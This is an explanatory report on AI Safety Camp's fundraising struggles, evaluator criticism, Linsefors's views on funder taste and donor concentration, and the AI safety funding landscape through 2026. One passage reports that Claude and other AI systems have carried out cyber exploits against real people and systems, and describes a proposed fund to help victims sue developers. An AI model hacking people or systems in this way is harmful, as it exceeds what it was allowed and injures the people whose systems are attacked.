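Oliver Habryka assessed the camp for the LTFF ahead of what he thought was the 2023 edition. The camp was starting to rely more on its research leads, so he gave more weight to the leads and their plans than to the results of earlier editions. He was unexcited about almost all of them. He considered funding only the few teams he liked, but in the end recommended against a grant. He wrote under Ellen and Linsefors's appeal that he still felt good about the LTFF's grants to earlier camps.

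Linsefors's uncertainty is a partial answer to this criticism. If nobody knows which perspective is right, one evaluator's lack of excitement is weak evidence against a project that starts from a different perspective. But Habryka was also unimpressed by the leads, and a programme that lets people follow their own ideas depends heavily on those people.

Thomas Kwa was more worried about Ellen's judgement. Ellen kept sharing Landry's writing, which Kwa was 90% sure was "obvious crankery", and some of the camp's work dealt with it directly. Kwa doubted that Ellen could tell such writing from good research, though he said he was not attacking Ellen's character. This ability mattered especially because many camp projects were conceptual, and people have often struggled to choose useful directions without experiments.

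Ellen replied that Landry had spent six hours discussing the argument with the researcher Anders Sandberg. Ellen thought that insiders who quickly dismiss outside work create an echo chamber. He argued that even someone 95% sure that the reasoning is unsound should care about the other 5%, because a proof that alignment can't work would change what everyone ought to do. But that is true of any argument with stakes this high, and researchers still have to choose which ones to read. Ellen conceded that he should not have shared some of the posts because they were not polished enough. Kwa still thought that if alignment is impossible, it is probably for a totally different reason.

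Lucius Bushnaq pointed out that Ellen had been posting similar material during his own camp, and that the camp was still excellent. Another commenter at first found Kwa's criticism helpful, but later decided that this part of it mattered less because Linsefors was responsible for most of the projects. That defence is weaker now that she no longer selects projects, although Kralisch still selects most of them.

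In January 2025 Gergő Gáspár, a former participant who founded AI safety and effective altruism groups in Hungary, gave several reasons why the camp struggled to raise money, including Ellen's public image. He also thought the bar for leads was probably too low, and that the worst projects made some of the most competent potential leads reluctant to be associated with the camp. He had not studied the projects himself and was relying on people he considered knowledgeable. He suggested that the camp could have people lead groups through established course material instead of running weak projects.

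Linsefors answered that the camp wanted to start worthwhile projects and collaborations that would not happen otherwise, not to attract high-profile leads, who could look for help at MATS or SPAR. But capable people who are not well known may also care what other projects the camp hosts, and these are the leads it needs. Neither Linsefors nor the person she was answering gave an example of a good lead who had stayed away. Another commenter wanted the camp to keep its wild projects but add more solid ones, so that newcomers would be less likely to give up on the field and able leads could build a reputation.

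### Underestimated influence and a fund for lawsuits

Linsefors suspects that well-meaning people, including safety researchers, do harm by underestimating their own power. In 2026 she suggested that some safety researchers advance AI capabilities because they think a result doesn't matter if it was obvious to them, or if someone else would have found it anyway. People who overestimate themselves, take on an important job and fail do harm only if others also overestimated them, she argued, whereas someone who underestimates themselves can publish a dangerous method without anyone else making a mistake. She therefore recommended giving extra weight to the possibility that one is powerful, since that is when one's actions matter. The idea came to her after a talk by the researcher Richard Ngo on how AI safety people had helped advance capabilities, and she thought it explained some of those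 cases but not all.

If she is right, the camp can't rely on leads to judge the downside of their own projects, because they are most likely to think an idea harmless when it seems most obvious to them. Organisers would still have to screen strictly for projects that could do damage, even if they are relaxed about which ones look promising. She saw the same mistake in public communication, where she thought many people feel they have to stay within the range of already acceptable views when they could try to shift it.

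Lindsey (2026), writing for a team at Anthropic in *Interpretability team priorities update*, acknowledged that Claude and other AI systems have carried out cyber exploits against real people and systems. To hold AI companies to account, Linsefors also asked whether anyone would run or fund an organisation that helps people sue OpenAI over hacking by its models, and other leading developers if their models do the same. It could give victims money to hire their own lawyers, or employ lawyers to sue for them. The discussion also touched on whether such a case could succeed, since the law is largely untested. A fund could help because few victims would want to pay for the first attempt themselves.

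## What funders support and what they leave out

In January 2024, when AI Safety Camp was short of money, Linsefors posted her guesses about where donations to AI safety do the most good. She thought the field had ignored cost-effectiveness because it had so much money, and could no longer afford to do so. She called the post a conversation starter and said she had done no calculations. She wanted to talk with people deciding on their own donations rather than debate again what Open Philanthropy should do.

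### Online services first, cheaper cities second

She gave her highest ranking to online services that a small team can offer to many people. One example was Alignment Ecosystem Development, whose volunteers maintain many of the field's information sites, including a list of training programmes and events. Another was BlueDot Impact, whose course material many independent study groups use, though she did not know whether it needed money. She later added Apart, which runs weekend research sprints. She also listed the camp because two people had run an edition with 133 participants, and disclosed that she was one of its organisers.

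Linsefors argued for paying the volunteers so that the websites would be reliable. People trust a list of events only if it is complete and current, and a volunteer project can stop at any time. She admitted that the group might manage without money, so the value of a donation depends on how likely the sites are to decline without it, which she did not estimate. The low cost of serving each extra visitor does not by itself justify a donation. At least one funder was persuaded. The Survival and Flourishing Fund's *SFF-2025 S-Process Recommendations Announcement* lists $91,000 for the group.

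Her online unconference also needs few staff, because the participants create the programme. In 2023 she proposed a camp project to hand the unconference over to others, and the project later received $10,000 from the LTFF.

Research hubs in cheaper cities came second. AI safety research is hard to do alone, and many people can't afford to live in London or the San Francisco Bay Area. A hub elsewhere makes starting easier and keeps salaries down. Her examples were the EA Hotel, where she had held her 2019 workshop, and a hub in Serbia. She guessed that hubs were less cost-effective than online services but could absorb more money.

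Linsefors expected governments to fund evaluations of AI models, interpretability, and prestigious academics and their teams. She did not expect them to fund training outside academia, obscure research directions or people without standard credentials, and she thought private donors could make a large difference there. A commenter noted that she recommended only field-building and gave no examples of the obscure research, and asked for some. There is a little evidence for her forecast. In late 2024 an LTFF manager mentioned a British government scheme for AI safety grants, but complained that such schemes were often short-lived and had large minimum grants.

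### Whose taste decides

Linsefors has said that people in AI safety long assumed there must be something wrong with anyone who couldn't get funding. She thinks funders' tastes are "not at all representative" of what most people consider good work. In an earlier post, she asked how good a project must be to get funded. She had read the LTFF's reports on its grants, but thought nobody could form a balanced view without knowing whom it rejected and why. The LTFF later published anonymised examples of applications it had narrowly rejected.

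Refusals from several funders are also weaker evidence than they look if the same people advise those funders. In their appeal for the tenth edition, the camp's organisers wrote that one evaluator had assessed them for both the LTFF and the Survival and Flourishing Fund (SFF). They described him as too busy, and he guessed that most of the projects did not interest him much.

The SFF's 2025 round is a better test, because several evaluators considered the same applicants. Twelve evaluators, divided into three tracks, estimated how much good additional money would do at each organisation. Jaan Tallinn, who provided the money, decided how much weight to give each evaluator. The camp got $200,000, all of it recommended by the three evaluators in the Freedom Track. The other two tracks and a simulated evaluator that averaged everyone's estimates recommended nothing for the camp. One of the Freedom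 Track evaluators was Zvi Mowshowitz, a writer who had already said that he would start with the camp if he were funding a talent funnel. Another was Nell Watson, who had brought projects to several editions of the camp and donated to it. The published table gives amounts by track, so it does not show what each evaluator recommended.

With different evaluators, the camp might have got nothing. But a zero in this table may only mean that other applicants seemed a better use of the money. MATS, for instance, got $289,000 from the Main Track and nothing from the other two. The evaluators' disagreement supports Linsefors's claim that taste matters a great deal, but it doesn't show that those who turned the camp down were wrong.

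She also thinks it helps applicants to know the evaluators. In reply to a post that played down networking, she wrote that its author must live in the Bay Area or possibly London. She had moved from Sweden to a shared house of effective altruists in London, where she met someone whose guidance led to a grant. Knowing the evaluators helps partly because an applicant with 500 words for a theory of change has to leave most of it out, and someone who doesn't know the reader has to guess which parts are obvious. Linsefors believed she had guessed wrong. She added that people with more contacts learn what evaluators care about, and that funders have reasons to keep this from the public, since applicants could exploit it.

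Linsefors bases this account mostly on her own experience, but the camp's history is consistent with it. In the same appeal, the organisers said they had spent little time networking and explaining their views to funders, and they partly blamed this for their financial situation.

### One dominant donor

A funder's taste matters more when there are few funders. Ben Todd of 80,000 Hours estimated in early 2025 that more than half of all philanthropic money for AI safety came from Good Ventures, the foundation of Dustin Moskovitz and Cari Tuna, through Open Philanthropy. Many organisations got about 80% of their budgets this way. Linsefors had talked with many people who disagreed with Open Philanthropy's choices, and concluded that even if Open Philanthropy had infinite money, other donors would still have something worth funding.

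A large donor's decision can also affect organisations it never funded. Ellen wrote in *11th edition of AI Safety Camp*, his December 2024 fundraiser, that the SFF had given the camp $30,000 in advance but no main grant. The SFF explained that it had been swamped with about 100 projects, and that money had become tighter after Open Philanthropy stopped funding the rationalist community, the movement around LessWrong.

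On the Effective Altruism Forum, Linsefors once accused Open Philanthropy of cutting a grant it had promised but not yet paid, after the SFF promised the same project money. The accusation turned out to be a misunderstanding. She was repeating a story from someone she trusted, in which Open Philanthropy cut its grant by exactly the amount the SFF had promised, even though the project could still use more money. She wrote that this was not acceptable behaviour, but also asked whether she was missing some context.

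Neel Nanda, an interpretability researcher, replied that Open Philanthropy had once reduced a grant to him in the same way and that he found it extremely reasonable. Linsefors asked whether he could have used more money, and apparently accepted his view when she learned that he couldn't. She then learned from someone involved in the original case that she had the order of events wrong. She corrected the post, apologised and wrote that Open Philanthropy had not broken any promises, although she still thought its handling was not ideal for encouraging other funders. She explained that she had been too quick to accuse it partly because she worried about AI safety having a single overwhelmingly dominant donor.

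The same worry arises when a large donor will pay whatever a project is missing. Suppose a project needs $100,000 and a smaller donor gives $30,000. The project still ends up with $100,000, and the large donor has $30,000 more to spend elsewhere. This is sensible if the project can't use more, but it leaves small donors little reason to support anything the large donor likes. Matching has the opposite effect. In its 2025 round, the Survival and Flourishing Fund offered part of its money as pledges to match outside donations, and one of its stated aims was a more diverse set of funders.

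### How the camp pays for itself

At the end of 2023 the camp had $99,000 from the SFF, but could spend it only on stipends. The organisers were keeping $255,000 from FTX in reserve in case its creditors claimed it, so they went unpaid and their operations coordinator had to leave. They estimated that a normal tenth edition would cost $313,000 and a minimal one $58,000, almost all of it to pay two organisers for four months.

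The organisers appealed for donations on Manifund, a crowdfunding site that returns the money if a project misses its minimum. By January 2024 five donors had offered $7,000 of the $28,000 minimum. The organisers thought $28,000 would pay for them to spend two and a half months getting research leads started, after which the leads would handle the rest. The appeal raised $65,500 after a two-week extension. The camp later found more money, and Ellen reported that the tenth edition had cost $189,000, including $110,000 for three organisers and $76,000 for stipends.

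The organisers described their plans for the eleventh edition at four levels of funding. The last column shows the extra money at each level divided by the number of extra projects it would pay for.

| Amount raised | What it would pay for | Projects | Cost per extra project |
|---|---|---|---|
| $15,000 | Informal support, no full edition | 10 | $1,500 |
| $40,000 | A full edition with two organisers | 25 | about $1,700 |
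| $70,000 | A third organiser | 35 | $3,000 |
| $300,000 | Stipends | 40 | $46,000 |

The last figure makes stipends look worse than they are, because they would go to people in all 40 projects. Still, it shows that paying organisers is much cheaper than paying participants. The fundraiser raised $45,115, a little more than the second level.

Gergő Gáspár, the former participant who criticised the camp's weaker projects in January 2025, thought the camp had an excellent record and that its trouble raising money had other causes, including its stipends. He had received about $900, but pointed out that SPAR did well without paying participants. Linsefors calculated that stipends made up 76% of the full budget and agreed that they provided not much more than 20% of the value, which was why they had the lowest priority. She thought they were probably worth paying to people in low-income countries,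 and otherwise preferred to save the money for future camps. Another commenter suspected that the $300,000 goal put people off, since few would notice that the minimum was only $15,000.

Gáspár also wanted separate budgets for research and advocacy, because many donors would pay for one but not the other. Ellen feared that the camp would split into factions that each raised their own money, and said the organisers spent at least half their time on work for everyone. The organisers had been willing to earmark donations a year earlier, and they soon agreed to do so again. For the eleventh edition, AI Safety Camp let donors choose an area if they gave at least $5,000. When that drive had raised $20,000, $15,000 of it had come from two donors for projects to stop or pause AI. Two donors are a tiny sample, but they chose the projects that supposedly made the camp hard to fund.

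Gáspár thought that Ellen's public statements made it hard for grantmakers to be associated with him. Linsefors agreed that Ellen's image was an obstacle to funding, and said this was the only one of Gáspár's explanations that the organisers knew to be true. But she wrote that there would be no camp without Ellen, and that pretending to be two programmes wouldn't help much. She suggested that worried donors give anonymously, as some already had. A foundation that publishes its grants can't do this as easily as an individual can.

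In his first version, Gáspár wrote that funding the camp would be "political suicide" for Open Philanthropy. The head of the Open Philanthropy team that had assessed the camp replied that the leaders' involvement in protests had played no part in the decision not to fund it, and was unlikely to weigh heavily in decisions about other training programmes. The team head did not give the reasons for the decision. Ellen had previously suggested some, including that the camp did not fit the funder's grant programmes and that he had publicly criticised Open Philanthropy for supporting AI companies.

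Gáspár's last explanation was poor communication. He had misunderstood several of the camp's decisions even though he had taken part in it, and he advised the organisers to publish answers to common objections. Linsefors said it was hard to guess what people would misunderstand, but his draft had inspired the organisers to start writing answers. She wanted more evidence before restructuring the camp, and argued that it had found money every year since 2017 by doing what the organisers thought best. However, the organisers worked without pay in one of those years, which makes that record less reassuring.

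Gáspár also warned that donors were staying away because other donors did, without anyone knowing why. Austin Chen gave $1,000 to the eleventh edition, but listed other donors' lack of enthusiasm among his reasons for not giving much more. He wondered whether Linsefors was leaving because of a lack of money. She answered that she was tired of organising and usually stopped after running the same event a few times.

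### Where the money is in late 2026

The LTFF announced its closure in August 2026. Parikh (2026), who led the fund, gave several reasons in *Closing the LTFF, Spending Down Funds, and a New AI Fund*. Few others made AI safety grants when the fund began, but several now make many, and the fund's managers had other work they considered more valuable. Some of the grants Parikh was most excited about, including some to individuals and some for work close to policy, also created legal risks for the Centre for Effective Altruism, which housed the fund. He found himself adjusting what he was willing to consider.

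This supports Linsefors's claim that good projects can miss out on funding for reasons unrelated to their merit. Parikh also described the fund's record as "mostly a reflection of particular people's judgement", which is why its successor has a new name. That description is close to Linsefors's view of funders' tastes.

About $2.8 million of the remaining money will go to existing applicants and similar projects, mainly through Lightcone Commons, a platform Oliver Habryka recently started. About $0.9 million will go to the successor, the Transformative AI Fund. Tallinn and Moskovitz are among the funders of the first Lightcone Commons round, which is expected to give away $15 million to $25 million. The LTFF gave just under $35 million in nine years.

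The new Transformative AI Fund is looking for the sort of work Linsefors expected governments to leave out. In *EA Funds is launching the Transformative AI Fund*, Lundin (2026) invites anyone to apply at any time and expects many of the best grants to go to projects the fund would not have known to ask for. Grants will usually be below $150,000. The fund also plans to publish quarterly reports on what it funds and why, which may help applicants without contacts, although the plan does not mention explaining rejections.

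Small donors have fewer vetted options for now. Giving What We Can explains in *Our plans for the Risks and Resilience Fund* that both funds it relied on for reducing catastrophic risks, the LTFF and one run by Longview Philanthropy, are closing. It approached eight possible replacements for evaluation in 2026, and only one was ready.

The technical safety team at Coefficient Giving, formerly Open Philanthropy, made more than $140 million in grants in 2025, up from $40 million the year before, with only three people investigating grants late that year. In September 2026, Stan reported in *AI safety's funding wave is waiting on the AI IPOs* that Coefficient Giving was giving the safety organisation Redwood Research a $36 million grant. Coefficient Giving is also looking for founders of ambitious new safety organisations through its *Project Tailwind*. Julian Hazell, who works there, estimated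 that only 30 to 60 people in the world seriously evaluate AI safety grants. Linsefors's point about taste and access therefore still matters, even though there is more money.

In January 2024, Linsefors wrote that the field had not had any new large donors for a while. That is changing. Anthropic's seven founders have pledged to give away 80% of their wealth, worth $37.8 billion at the company's February 2026 valuation. The pledges are not legally binding, and nobody knows how much will go to AI safety. But *Open questions in AI safety grantmaking* (Chen, 2026) noted in November that Anthropic had gone public, which should make it easier for its founders and staff to sell shares and donate the proceeds.

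More donors would weaken the dominance of a single one, but they may not be very independent of each other. Some people worry that money from Anthropic will favour the company's own approach to safety. Chen suspects that Tallinn and Moskovitz also have much of their wealth invested in AI. He asked how likely the leading AI companies are to lose about 80% of their value or revenue within two years, which could shrink much of the field's funding at once. One person quoted an estimate of 10% from Claude, Anthropic's model, but would have guessed higher.

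Plentiful money would also change Linsefors's ranking. Lundin expects organisations to become scarcer than money, so the amount a project can usefully spend would matter more and its cost per person would matter less. Linsefors guesses that this would favour hubs over online services.

Little of the new money seems to have reached AI Safety Camp. In late January 2026 the camp had raised nothing on Manifund for its twelfth edition. One donor then gave $40,000, and by November the only other donations on Ellen's Manifund page for that edition came to $290. Even if the SFF matched all of it, the total would be about $80,600, compared with the $126,000 the camp wanted for basic costs.

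The new funders may not fill the gap. The camp's budget is small enough for the Transformative AI Fund, but that fund supports new organisations and new projects, and the camp is about to run its twelfth edition. Lightcone Commons has no such restriction, but Habryka started it, and he recommended against LTFF funding for the camp. He won't decide alone, since each funder there chooses which evaluators to follow.
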